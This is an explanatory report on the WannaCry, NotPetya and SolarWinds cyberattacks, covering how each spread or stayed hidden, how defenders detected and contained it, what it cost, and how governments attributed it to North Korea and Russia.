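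Faster coordination would probably have spared some of the 46 trusts that were disrupted without being infected, since they could have been told promptly which precautions were necessary. It might also have protected some of the 34 infected trusts. The number of trusts reporting attacks rose from four to 16 between 1 pm and 4 pm. An order at 1 pm to block the file-sharing channel at the firewall could have reached some of the later ones in time, though many may already have had the worm, since reports lag behind infections. Patching would have taken too long to help much that afternoon.

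The changes that followed dealt with most of these failings. Hospitals now had to confirm within 48 hours that they had plans to act on a serious alert. NHS Digital opened a 24-hour helpline and a text message system for when email fails, and NHS England wrote a handbook setting out the national roles in a cyber attack. By February 2018, NHS England had moved £21 million to the most exposed major trauma centres and ambulance trusts.

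### Naming North Korea

The first clue to the culprit came within about three days, when the researcher Neel Mehta pointed out that a February 2017 version of WannaCry contained the same function as Contopee, malware linked to the Lazarus Group. That group is associated with North Korea and blamed for the 2014 attack on Sony and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. The function disguised the malware's traffic as an ordinary encrypted web connection, using a fixed list of 75 codes chosen at random, and it made the same technical errors in both programs. Kryptos Logic judged this more telling than the usual copying of code between programmers, but added that someone outside the group could have studied the method and reproduced it without much difficulty.

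Britain and the United States did not formally blame North Korea until December. Ben Wallace, the British security minister, had told the BBC in late October that the government believed North Korea was responsible. Thomas Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea in a *Wall Street Journal* article on 18 December and repeated the charge at a press briefing the next day. The British Foreign Office made its own statement on 19 December, 221 days after the outbreak. According to Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the Foreign Office said it was "highly likely" that the Lazarus Group was behind the attack, a step below the strongest wording British assessors use.

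Neither government published much of its evidence at the time. Bossert said the accusation was based on evidence and that other governments and Microsoft agreed with it. The US Justice Department gave the details in September 2018, when it made public its charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. It described the email accounts, internet addresses and shared code that it said connected him and others to WannaCry and the Sony attack. Investigators could not have assembled all of that in the first weeks, which probably explains part of the seven-month delay.

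### What would have happened without the kill switch

After the kill switch was activated, every machine the worm reached contacted the sinkholed domain, which left a record of the worm's later spread. Between 15 May and mid-September, officials found a further 92 organisations across the NHS, including 21 trusts, whose systems had tried to contact the domain. Some of those contacts may have come from security staff checking the address. If all of them were infections, then without the kill switch the worm would have locked devices at up to 55 trusts instead of 34, not counting any further trusts that those extra machines would have infected.

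The worldwide estimates are much larger and less reliable. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) counted 416,989 connections by the morning of 19 May, nearly all from infections that the kill switch had stopped. After two weeks, Kryptos Logic had recorded about 727,000 internet addresses. It estimated that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, and thought the worm could otherwise have infected tens of millions of machines. In June, Neino estimated that more than 60 million attempts had been blocked in a month, and that these could have affected at least 10 to 15 million machines.

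The company had an interest in a high figure, and its estimates do not fit together well. It first wrote that the ransomware had hit a few hundred thousand systems before the switch took effect, then told Congress that one to two million might have been affected in that period. An internet address may represent one computer or a whole office, and an unpatched machine can be infected repeatedly, so counting attempts exaggerates the number of victims. But it also leaves out the machines that blocked copies would have gone on to infect if the switch had not stopped them. It seems clear that many owners had still not patched weeks later. On 8 and 9 June the switch stopped about 275,000 attempts at one hospital on the US east coast, and Neino thought its managers probably never knew.

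Wired-Gov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018) reports that the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, concluded that the NHS was lucky that the attack came on a Friday afternoon in the summer and that someone found the kill switch relatively quickly. Most GP practices were closed for the weekend, which gave staff two days to patch. Without the switch, 56 per cent of practices would have opened on Monday unpatched and with the worm still active.

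Hutchins warned on 13 May that others could easily release a version without the check, and someone did so almost at once. msuiche (2017), in *One new wave stopped today but the worse is yet to come*, described two new versions on 14 May. One used a different domain, which he registered, stopping about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading it further. The other had no kill switch, but its ransomware file was damaged, so it spread without encrypting anything. A version with another new domain appeared the next day, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported that the company had registered that domain.

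Kryptos Logic thought that people with basic skills had made the new versions of WannaCry by editing the original program. These versions hardly spread, partly because researchers quickly bought the new kill-switch domains and partly because many organisations had by then patched or closed the vulnerable channel. A working version without a kill switch would have done far more damage on the Friday than on the Sunday. Many machines were still vulnerable to the same exploit, however, and NotPetya used it on 27 June.

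## NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya began on Tuesday 27 June 2017, 46 days after WannaCry. It entered organisations through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program whose updates the attackers had tampered with, and then copied itself across each victim's network. It wiped computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, and at multinational firms with offices in the country. The attackers distributed it for a little over three hours, then stopped on their own. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, while Britain and the United States did so nearly eight months after the attack.

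### Entry through M.E.Doc

Businesses in Ukraine use M.E.Doc to deal with the tax authorities. *The MeDoc Connection*, an investigation by Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported that about 80 per cent of them had it. An executive at the developer, Intellect Service, said it ran on a million machines, a figure repeated in Associated Press' *Ukrainian police seize software company's servers, block second attack* (2017).

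The attackers added a backdoor, hidden code that let them control a machine remotely, to some of the program's updates. The security company ESET examined every M.E.Doc update released that year and found the backdoor in three, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June (*Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor*, 2017). The backdoor contacted M.E.Doc's own update server every two minutes, so its traffic resembled an ordinary check for updates. It sent the attackers email passwords and the official registration number of each organisation whose accounts the machine held, so they could tell whose network they had entered. It also ran any commands or files that the server sent back.

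On 27 June the attackers logged in to the update server with an administrator's stolen password and redirected its traffic to a machine they controlled. Backdoors that contacted the server then received NotPetya and ran it. Cisco's and ESET's findings indicate that the June update contained only the backdoor, although Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a case study of the Danish shipping company Maersk, describes the malware itself as lying dormant from 22 June.

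The dwell time was at least 74 days, from the April update to the attack. The one good chance to shorten it came on 18 May, when the attackers used the backdoor to send out a different piece of ransomware. It infected few machines, and ESET suspects this was because a clean M.E.Doc update the day before had replaced the backdoored version on most customers' computers. Tracing that ransomware to its source could have revealed the backdoor almost six weeks before NotPetya.

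### How it spread inside a network

Once inside a network, NotPetya spread to other machines using stolen passwords and EternalBlue, the leaked NSA tool that WannaCry had used. Windows kept recent users' passwords in memory, and NotPetya copied them and used them to log in to other machines on the same network. The method came from Mimikatz, a program that the French researcher Benjamin Delpy had written to demonstrate the weakness. In WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), Delpy explains that the combination could infect an unpatched computer and then use its passwords to reach patched ones. Organisations that had installed Microsoft's patch after WannaCry therefore had only partial protection.

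According to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a reference work on international cyber law, NotPetya's makers meant it to spread only through internal networks, and it went abroad because multinationals had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of the company. It does not seem to have searched the internet at random for victims, as Slammer and WannaCry did. This probably also explains its speed, because a company network is full of similar machines that trust one another, so each infected machine finds new victims much sooner than it would by trying random addresses.

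The fastest times come from ISSP, a Kyiv security company that was monitoring clients' networks that day. Its staff told WIRED that NotPetya brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds and fully infected part of a major transit hub in 16 seconds, but did not say how many machines either network had. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the worm spread through Maersk in seven minutes and that the encryption that followed took about an hour. If NotPetya started from one Maersk machine and reached all 49,000 computers that the company later replaced, infections doubled about every 27 seconds, which is slower than Slammer but roughly ten times faster than the estimate for WannaCry. The doubling time could have been longer, because Maersk may have replaced computers that the worm never reached.

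NotPetya forced each infected computer to restart after an hour or two and then left it unusable, which limited the time it had to spread the worm, as Sophos' *NotPetya campaign* explains. Sophos told readers that anyone not yet hit probably would not be hit at all.

### Destruction disguised as ransomware

NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin to unlock the victim's files, but payment could not have worked. The malware encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to find its operating system, and no key existed to reverse this. US-CERT, then the US government's computer emergency team, thought it unlikely that anyone could restore the files even if the attackers received the payment and the victim's identification code. While NotPetya encrypted the disk, it showed a fake message about repairing disk errors, which encouraged people to leave the machine running.

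The attackers had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July, when someone emptied the account. A message then appeared offering to unlock every file for a far larger sum, though the Associated Press could not tell whether the offer was serious. Cisco Talos concluded with high confidence that the purpose was destruction rather than money. The ransom demand may have been meant to make a state's attack look like crime, at least for a while.

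Researchers still disagree about what else the attackers wanted. ISSP's staff think the attackers were also covering their tracks, since wiping a network destroys the evidence of earlier spying. Cisco Talos noted that the attackers had given up their access to most Ukrainian businesses, and judged with moderate confidence that they would not have done so without another way into the most important targets. Craig Williams of Cisco argued that the attackers meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, but many other researchers think the damage abroad was accidental. The worm's infection of Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, is easier to explain as an accident.

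### The afternoon of 27 June

Cisco's investigators could time the attack closely because the redirected update server had recorded thousands of connection errors. They compared these with data from their customers' computers and found no organisation newly infected outside the period the errors covered. The table converts their times to Kyiv time (UTC+3) and adds events from other accounts.

| Event | Kyiv time | Time since the first infections |
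|---|---|---|
| Attackers log in to the update server | 27 June, 11:57 am | 14 minutes before |
| Server begins passing traffic to the attackers | 12:12 pm | 0 |
| Maersk's systems are down worldwide | 1:21 pm | 1 h 9 min |
| Last redirected connection | 3:31 pm | 3 h 19 min |
| Attackers restore the server's settings | 3:33 pm | 3 h 21 min |
| Cisco's specialists arrive in Ukraine | 29 June, evening | 2 days |
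| Cisco reports key evidence from the logs | 1 July | 4 days |
| Police block and seize the M.E.Doc servers | 4 July | 7 days |

According to WIRED, victims were calling for help during the morning, and ISSP's founder was answering calls by noon. The server's records make this timing unlikely, and the calls probably came in the early afternoon.

An ISSP researcher reached Oschadbank, one of Ukraine's largest banks, half an hour after a call for help and found about 90 per cent of several thousand computers locked. ISSP's founder told every executive who called to disconnect the whole company immediately, but many had already lost their networks. The National Bank of Ukraine counted some 30 affected banks, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Law enforcers prevent Petya.A virus attack on July 4*. NotPetya also hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies and two airports.

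The government could not lead a response that afternoon because the worm had disabled most of its agencies. "The government was dead," the infrastructure minister, Volodymyr Omelyan, told WIRED. Even a working cyber agency could have done little for a bank that lost its network in 45 seconds. An early public instruction to switch off any machine running M.E.Doc might have helped organisations infected later in the afternoon, but nobody could have issued it before identifying M.E.Doc as the source.

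At Maersk, staff ran through the Copenhagen headquarters telling colleagues to unplug their computers, and disconnecting the global network took more than two hours. If the seven-minute figure is right, the worm had finished spreading long before then. Switching a computer off before its forced restart may still have saved some data, since most of the encryption happened after the restart. Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of its domain controllers, which record who may use which systems. The domain controllers had been copying their data to one another, and NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. Employees flew its hard drive to England. Maersk had restored its global applications 13 days after the attack, but full recovery took several more weeks.

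### What private researchers offered

Cisco learned of the attack from contacts in Ukraine and assigned researchers in several countries to investigate. They reached M.E.Doc's developer a little over four hours after they started, according to a conference talk by Rascagneres and Maynor (2017). The release lasted three hours and 19 minutes, so they would have been too late to stop it even if they had started at the first infection.

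Later that day, Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, found a way to protect individual machines. Before doing its damage, NotPetya checked the Windows folder for a file with its own name, perfc, and stopped if it found one. Creating an empty file with that name therefore protected a computer, and researchers called this a vaccine. Unlike the WannaCry kill switch, it worked only on computers where someone had created the file before NotPetya arrived, and it came too late for most victims.

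### The police raid

Two Cisco specialists reached Ukraine on the evening of 29 June, and the developer gave them its log files and access to its engineers. But the developer publicly denied for a week that its software had spread the malware, before admitting the break-in on 5 July.

Ukrainian police had seized the company's servers the day before, as the head of the cyber police, Serhiy Demedyuk, confirmed in Reuters' *Police Seize Servers of Ukrainian Software Firm Suspected of Malware Attack* (2017). Officers with assault rifles lined up the employees and broke down a door, although the founder had offered them the key.

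The interior minister, Arsen Avakov, said the raid had stopped a second attack. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cyber police, SBU, prosecutors prevent new Petya malware attack* (2017), he said the attack began at 1:40 pm on 4 July and would have peaked at 4 pm, but police blocked it before 3 pm. If so, they contained it in less than an hour and 20 minutes, far faster than any other government response that summer. The claim rests on Avakov's word, however, and the Associated Press could not establish what the second attack consisted of or how large it was.

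The police had reason to fear a second attack. SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials* reports that the attackers had also used M.E.Doc to spread ransomware that imitated WannaCry. Their backdoor was still on customers' machines. Seizing the servers a week after the first infections cut off the known route to those machines, so the raid may have prevented further harm even if no second attack was under way.

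### How much damage it did

The most common estimate of NotPetya's damage is more than $10 billion worldwide. It comes from a White House assessment that Bossert confirmed to WIRED after leaving the administration. The White House did not publish its method, and later accounts, including Idaho National Laboratory's, give the same figure.

The losses that individual companies reported give a firmer minimum. WIRED lists $870 million for the drug maker Merck, about $400 million each for FedEx and the French building group Saint-Gobain, $188 million for the food company Mondelēz and $129 million for the consumer goods maker Reckitt Benckiser. Maersk's chairman estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million, though most of the employees WIRED interviewed suspected this was too low, and a former executive later put it at $350 million. The six companies' losses total about $2.3 billion. More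 than three-quarters of the $10 billion would have to come from Ukraine, from companies that published no figures, and from customers and suppliers.

Other estimates are much lower. The Moscow Times' *Britain Says Russian Military Behind NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018) puts the worldwide total at $900 million, barely more than Merck's loss alone. ICDS's *Responding to “the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History”* (2018), an analysis from an Estonian think tank, gives "over $1 billion". US prosecutors later counted nearly $1 billion for just three victims: FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express, a large US drug manufacturer and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. That is less than the combined losses Merck and FedEx gave, even though the prosecutors' count includes the same companies.

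Estimates for Ukraine are the least certain. ICDS says that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 per cent of its annual output and disabled 10 per cent of its computers. WIRED attributes the 10 per cent figure to one unnamed official. ISSP knew of at least 300 affected companies, while Ukraine's cyber police confirmed to Cisco that more than 2,000 were affected. A week after the attack, Ukrainian officials had still not published a national total, though Omelyan said that it had cost his own department millions of dollars.

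Money is also a poor measure of the harm to the hospitals. Heritage Valley, the Pennsylvania group, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020).

### Naming Russia

Security companies were again ahead of most governments. By 4 July, ESET had attributed the attack to a group it called TeleBots, which it had already linked to other attacks on Ukraine. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, blamed Russian secret services at about the same time. It said the same hackers had attacked the country's power grid in December 2016, and that their aim this time was to destroy data and spread panic, according to DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018).

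In November 2017, the CIA concluded with "high confidence" that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had created NotPetya. The Washington Post reported this in January 2018, citing classified reports, and UNIAN's *Russian military was behind NotPetya cyberattack in Ukraine, CIA concludes* summarises the story. The CIA declined to comment, so this was a leak and not a public attribution.

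Britain formally blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* gives the NCSC's assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, stronger wording than the "highly likely" Britain had used for North Korea and WannaCry. The White House followed a few hours later, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promising "international consequences". Volz and Young (2018), in *White House blames Russia for 'reckless' NotPetya cyber attack*, report that it had planned to publish at the same time as Britain but held back because of a school shooting in Florida. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Denmark also blamed Russia.

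Volz and Young write that the US government had been quicker to blame other countries, especially North Korea, for such attacks. But the WannaCry attribution took 220 days, only about two weeks less than this one. Their sources did describe a political obstacle. Some officials worried that blaming Russia without imposing a penalty would raise the question of why the United States was not retaliating. Others thought the statement needed no explanation, because the country also carries out covert operations that it cannot discuss.

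Russia denied responsibility. President Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the accusations "unfounded and baseless" and part of a "Russophobic campaign". The Russian embassy in London said that the British statement was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The British statement included no technical evidence, and the White House statement was brief. Outsiders therefore could not easily check the case for Russian responsibility at that point, although six governments and several security companies had reached the same view.

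The United States imposed its first penalty on 15 March 2018, when the Treasury sanctioned five organisations and 19 people, including the GRU and Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. The announcement, U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, covered election interference and intrusions into critical infrastructure as well as NotPetya. The European Union did not impose sanctions over NotPetya until July 2020.

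On 15 October 2020, more than three years after the attack, a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. Prosecutors accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. The indictment named the officers and their unit and described their roles, in far more detail than the statements of 2018. The charges remain accusations unless a court convicts them.

### What the delay cost

Earlier attribution would not have saved any computers from NotPetya, because the worm had stopped spreading months before governments blamed anyone for it. Within a week, defenders knew how the attackers had got in, and owners could remove M.E.Doc, change their passwords and install the patch without knowing who was responsible.

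The delay would have mattered if an earlier accusation could have discouraged Russia from further attacks. Two major attacks came between NotPetya and the British statement. In October 2017 the BadRabbit ransomware disrupted the Kyiv metro and Odessa airport, and Britain blamed the GRU for it a year later in *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*. On 9 February 2018, six days before Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. US prosecutors attribute that attack to Unit 74455 as well. A statement in November, when the CIA reached its conclusion, would have come after BadRabbit but before the Olympics.

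It probably would not have prevented the Olympic attack either. Prosecutors say that in April 2018, two months after the public attribution and weeks after the sanctions, the same unit targeted the investigators of a nerve agent poisoning in Britain. They say it also attacked Georgian organisations in 2018 and 2019. Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, called the lack of a proper response "almost an invitation to escalate more", a criticism of weak penalties as well as slow ones. ICDS also doubted that naming a state has much effect, and thought that charging or sanctioning individuals and expelling diplomats would be more likely to deter attacks.

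The delay may have made countermeasures harder to justify legally. Countermeasures are otherwise illegal actions that a state can sometimes take in response to a wrongful act against it. Their purpose must be to make the responsible state stop, and the injured state must normally call on it to stop first. The NotPetya outbreak was over by February 2018, so any government that wanted to use countermeasures would have had to justify them by Russia's continuing operations.

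## SolarWinds, 2019 to 2021

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, spent months of 2020 inside the networks of US federal agencies before anyone in government understood how it had got in. It had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, network-monitoring software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. NotPetya's makers had also hidden a backdoor in a trusted program's updates, but the SVR wanted to read email and documents and took care not to disrupt anything. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, traced the backdoor in December 2020. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion about a day after SolarWinds learned of the backdoor.

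### The tampered updates

SolarWinds at first traced the break-in to the autumn of 2019, and GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) starts its account that September. A month after GAO published it, the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said that the intruders were doing "very early recon activities" in January 2019, The Independent reported. That would mean the breach went undetected for nearly two years, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO* (2021). The intruders had much less time in the networks of SolarWinds' customers, because the first tampered updates came out in late March 2020, about eight and a half months before FireEye exposed the tampering.

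The intruders first practiced by adding test code to Orion. In February 2020 they began to add the backdoor, and customers could download the affected updates until early June. CrowdStrike, a security firm that SolarWinds hired, later found that the intruders had planted a program on the server that turns Orion's source code into the finished product. When a build began, the program replaced one source file with a tampered copy, then restored the original after the build. SolarWinds' programmers therefore saw clean code, and the company signed the update with its own digital certificate, which customers' computers use to check that an update is genuine.

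After a customer installed the update, the backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information about the machine and contacted a web domain that the intruders controlled. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* explains that the attack worked only if the customer had deployed the update and the network was connected to the internet. The address that the backdoor looked up contained the victim's network name in coded form, so the intruders could tell whose network they had reached, as NotPetya's makers could through M.E.Doc.

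The intruders used this information to choose targets. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. Leaving the rest alone also reduced the chance that someone would notice. A National Security Council official said the victims included nine federal agencies. In the compromised networks, the intruders installed more malware and began using legitimate accounts. In some, they stole the key that an organisation's login server uses to sign proofs of identity for its staff, then forged these proofs and read email stored in Microsoft's cloud.

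### Why federal monitoring missed it

CISA's intrusion-detection system for civilian agencies, EINSTEIN, checks traffic between their networks and the internet against signatures, or patterns taken from known attacks. Nobody had identified this backdoor, so EINSTEIN had no signature for it. GAO had criticised this limitation in January 2016, noting that the system did not look for departures from normal network behaviour.

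A system that did look for unusual behaviour might also have missed the backdoor. FireEye found that the backdoor's messages imitated the ones Orion normally sends to SolarWinds, and that the intruders mostly used servers in the victim's own country. An Orion server contacting an unfamiliar domain was still unusual, but an analyst would have had to notice this in the traffic of a whole department.

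By using American servers, the hackers also took advantage of a legal limit on the NSA, which collects intelligence abroad and cannot freely monitor networks inside the United States. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers knew this and deliberately worked through American internet companies. The FBI can obtain a warrant for a domestic server, but only after it has some reason to suspect that server.

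CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in June 2021 that agencies could have neutralised the SolarWinds backdoor by setting their firewalls to block outgoing connections from Orion servers. It had seen this work on some networks, but said the measure would not suit every agency or stop every kind of intrusion. Orion servers held passwords and had access to much of the network they monitored, so they were an obvious candidate for such a restriction even if no one suspected SolarWinds.

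### The warnings of 2020

Justice Department staff noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020, more than six months before the public learned of the attack, Kim Zetter reported in WIRED in 2023. The department called in Mandiant, FireEye's incident-response business, and consulted Microsoft. Investigators suspected that someone had exploited a flaw in Orion, but SolarWinds' engineers could not find one. Contact between the investigators and the company stopped in July, and the department bought Orion a month later. The department said it had told CISA about the incident at the time.

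The engineers may have failed because they searched Orion's source code for a programming mistake. That search would have found nothing, since the intruders had altered the code only while SolarWinds was building the product. FireEye found the altered code in December by taking apart the finished program.

Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) recounts that in 2020 SolarWinds received separate reports of suspicious activity involving Orion from Palo Alto Networks, another security company, and the executive office of the U.S. Trustee Program, a part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases. The trustee office's report was probably the episode Zetter described. SolarWinds could not determine the cause of the activity in either case.

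A third firm, Volexity, had been removing the same intruders from an American think tank's network since late 2019. When they came back in June and July 2020, Volexity suspected the think tank's Orion server but could not establish how they had used it. By that summer, several organisations had part of the evidence. SolarWinds was best placed to connect the reports, since it had heard from at least two customers and made the software they shared.

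If the investigators had found the backdoor in late May, the intruders would have had at most about two months in customers' networks instead of more than eight. Many of the most valuable victims would probably still have lost some email. But the last tampered updates were still available to download at that point, and customers could have disconnected Orion months earlier.

On 14 December 2020, SolarWinds told investors about the attack, but it did not disclose the two earlier reports until 11 January 2021. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its head of security in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including those about the December filing, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

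### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye detected an intruder in its own network in November 2020. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, later said that the security team had noticed a second phone registered for two-step login on an employee's account. The team asked the employee, who had not registered it. Someone had stolen his password and added the phone to log in as him.

FireEye announced on 8 December that a state-backed attacker had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences, but it had not yet publicly connected the theft to SolarWinds. Its investigators traced the earliest sign of the intruder to an Orion server, took the Orion program apart and found the backdoor. Mandiant told SolarWinds on 12 December, two days before the 14 December filing. FireEye took between two and six weeks to find the cause of its own intrusion, even though its business was investigating break-ins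 and it had the affected machines.

FireEye published its analysis on 13 December, including the domain the backdoor contacted, so anyone with old network records could search for it. According to GAO, Microsoft and other companies then redirected traffic away from that domain. The backdoor would shut itself down if it received certain internet addresses in reply, and the companies used this as a kill switch. As with WannaCry, private companies had stopped the malware everywhere at about the same time. But on the networks that mattered most, the intruders had already installed other ways in, which the kill switch did not affect.

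### The directive and the coordination group

CISA issued its emergency directive on Sunday 13 December, the day after SolarWinds learned of the backdoor. It required agencies to disconnect or switch off affected versions of Orion and report by noon on Monday that they had done so. Agencies that could copy a machine's memory and disks for investigators were to disconnect it but leave it on, while others were to switch it off, losing whatever was in its memory. The table combines the GAO's timeline of the federal response with the earlier events.

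| Event | Date | Time since SolarWinds learned of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders first probe SolarWinds' network | January 2019 | About 23 months before |
| First tampered updates available | Late March 2020 | About 8½ months before |
| Justice Department notices odd traffic | Late May 2020 | About 6½ months before |
| FireEye detects its own intrusion | November 2020 | 2 to 6 weeks before |
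| Mandiant informs SolarWinds | 12 December 2020 | 0 |
| CISA issues its emergency directive | 13 December 2020 | 1 day |
| Agencies announce the coordination group | 16 December 2020 | 4 days |
| Agencies say the intruder is likely Russian | 5 January 2021 | 24 days |
| United States names the SVR and announces sanctions | 15 April 2021 | 124 days |
| CISA orders further steps to remove the intruders | 22 April 2021 | 131 days |
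| President Biden signs the cybersecurity order | 12 May 2021 | 151 days |
| CISA's main deadline for removal | 16 July 2021 | 216 days |

The directive came soon after detection, but by 13 December the intruders had been able to access customers' networks for up to eight months. The accounts and other malware they had acquired in that time were now a greater danger than the Orion backdoor. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, said in January 2021 that about 30 per cent of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, so disconnecting Orion could not have protected them.

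The White House formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group made up of the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), with support from the NSA. The group met daily at first and later a few times a week. ODNI sent the National Security Council daily reports, and the FBI deployed its Cyber Action Team to gather evidence from victims. Private companies took part, but they did not become formal partners until a similar group was set up for the Microsoft Exchange incident a few months later.

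Much of the group's output was advice. On 17 December CISA described the intruders' methods, and the NSA explained how to detect forged login credentials for cloud services. The FBI sent companies a notice on 21 December to help them work out whether the intruders had exploited their copies of Orion. On 24 December CISA released a free tool called Sparrow for finding suspicious activity in Microsoft's cloud services. By 6 January it had issued three supplements to the directive, mostly to clarify which versions of Orion were affected and which agencies could use.

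Removing the intruders took far longer than disconnecting Orion. The coordination group had dissolved by 19 April, three days before CISA issued binding instructions for the agencies where the intruders had gone beyond the original backdoor. In May, CISA published the full procedure, which included isolating the affected network, removing the intruders and rebuilding systems, with a deadline of 16 July or 90 days after discovery. By August, four agencies had completed the preparatory steps and had finished or planned the removal, with some departures from the procedure. Another four had completed only the preparatory steps and did not have to go further, based on their findings. In January 2022, GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access.

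### What slowed the agencies

Missing records of network activity, or logs, were a large part of the problem. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. On the day of the directive, 180 days of logs went back only to mid-June and 90 days only to mid-September, so neither covered the spring, when the backdoor first became active. Eight of the 12 agencies that gave GAO their reviews said gaps in logs and network coverage had kept them from responding quickly. SC Media reported this as half of all 24 major agencies, but the other 12 had not submitted reviews. Five agencies had to buy new tools or reconfigure existing ones.

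Of the 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA, five had observed anomalous activity, 14 had not, and four gave no answer or said the question did not apply. Six agencies said they could not produce enough data to determine what had happened. Some of the 14 may have reported no anomalies only because they lacked the logs to detect them.

Only five of the 24 major agencies declared SolarWinds a "major incident", although the National Security Council had counted nine compromised agencies. Agencies must report a major incident to Congress within seven days of concluding that one has occurred. An incident qualifies if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm or involves a large breach of personal data, so an agency could find intruders in its network and still decide that the incident did not qualify. Two agencies said that their information and systems were not compromised, and another said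 that the incident did not meet the definition. The other 16 gave no explanation.

Officials also had trouble passing on what they knew. The intelligence office told GAO that law enforcement, companies and intelligence agencies worked with information at different levels of classification, which slowed sharing. CISA had difficulty passing on data from law enforcement. Staff distributed material by hand, and both agencies wanted a shared channel other than email. SC Media blames "statutory restrictions" for most of this, but GAO mentions only restrictions on sharing and does not say which were set by law. Some contracts also barred the companies that run federal systems from telling CISA or the FBI about threats they had seen there.

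Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 addressed several of these failures. It told officials to set minimum periods for keeping logs and to change contract terms that prevented companies from sharing information. The White House budget office published the logging rules in August, with four tiers from "not effective" to "advanced". By October CISA had recommended new contract language, and in November it published standard procedures for responding to incidents. The order also led to guidelines for testing software suppliers' source code. Those tests alone would probably not have caught the Orion backdoor, which was in the source code only during a build.

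### Blaming Russia

On 18 December 2020, Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, said that Russia was clearly responsible for the attack. President Donald Trump played it down the next day and suggested that China might have done it. On 5 January 2021, 24 days after SolarWinds learned of the backdoor and two weeks before the administration left office, the four agencies responding to the attack said that the intruders were "likely Russian in origin", but did not name an organisation.

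On 15 April 2021, Biden's administration formally attributed the attack to the SVR, and US intelligence agencies had high confidence in the attribution. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) quotes the government's description of the attack as part of a "broad-scope cyber espionage campaign". Britain blamed the SVR on the same day, though the NCSC said only that the SVR was "highly likely" to be responsible.

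The public attribution came 124 days after SolarWinds learned of the backdoor, a little over half the time Britain took to attribute WannaCry or NotPetya. Those two attacks became visible on the day they began, so their count starts at the launch. Counted from the first tampered updates, the SolarWinds attribution took more than a year. Unlike the statements about NotPetya, it came with a penalty. The same day, Biden signed an order authorising sanctions for harmful Russian activities, including cyberattacks. The Treasury sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services, and the United States expelled ten officials from Russia's diplomatic mission. Russia denied involvement.

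The penalties also covered other conduct, including election interference, so they are weak evidence of how seriously Washington took the espionage. Governments routinely spy on one another, and most do not treat spying, unlike destruction, as a breach of international law. GAO pointed out that the intruders could also have used their access for far more destructive operations. If defenders had found the backdoor in the spring or summer of 2020, they could not have known whether the intruders would spy or cause damage.

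### The review that never took place

Biden's order required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that would investigate major incidents, starting with SolarWinds. The order set no deadline, and the board did not yet exist in December 2021.

The department set up the board in February 2022 and had it first review a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The board's second report covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies. The board never reviewed SolarWinds, and experts told ProPublica that the reasons remain unclear. One possible reason is that the National Security Council had already conducted a 60-day review with the coordination group's agencies. That review was for official use only, and GAO could describe only its general themes, such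 as better sharing of intelligence with companies.

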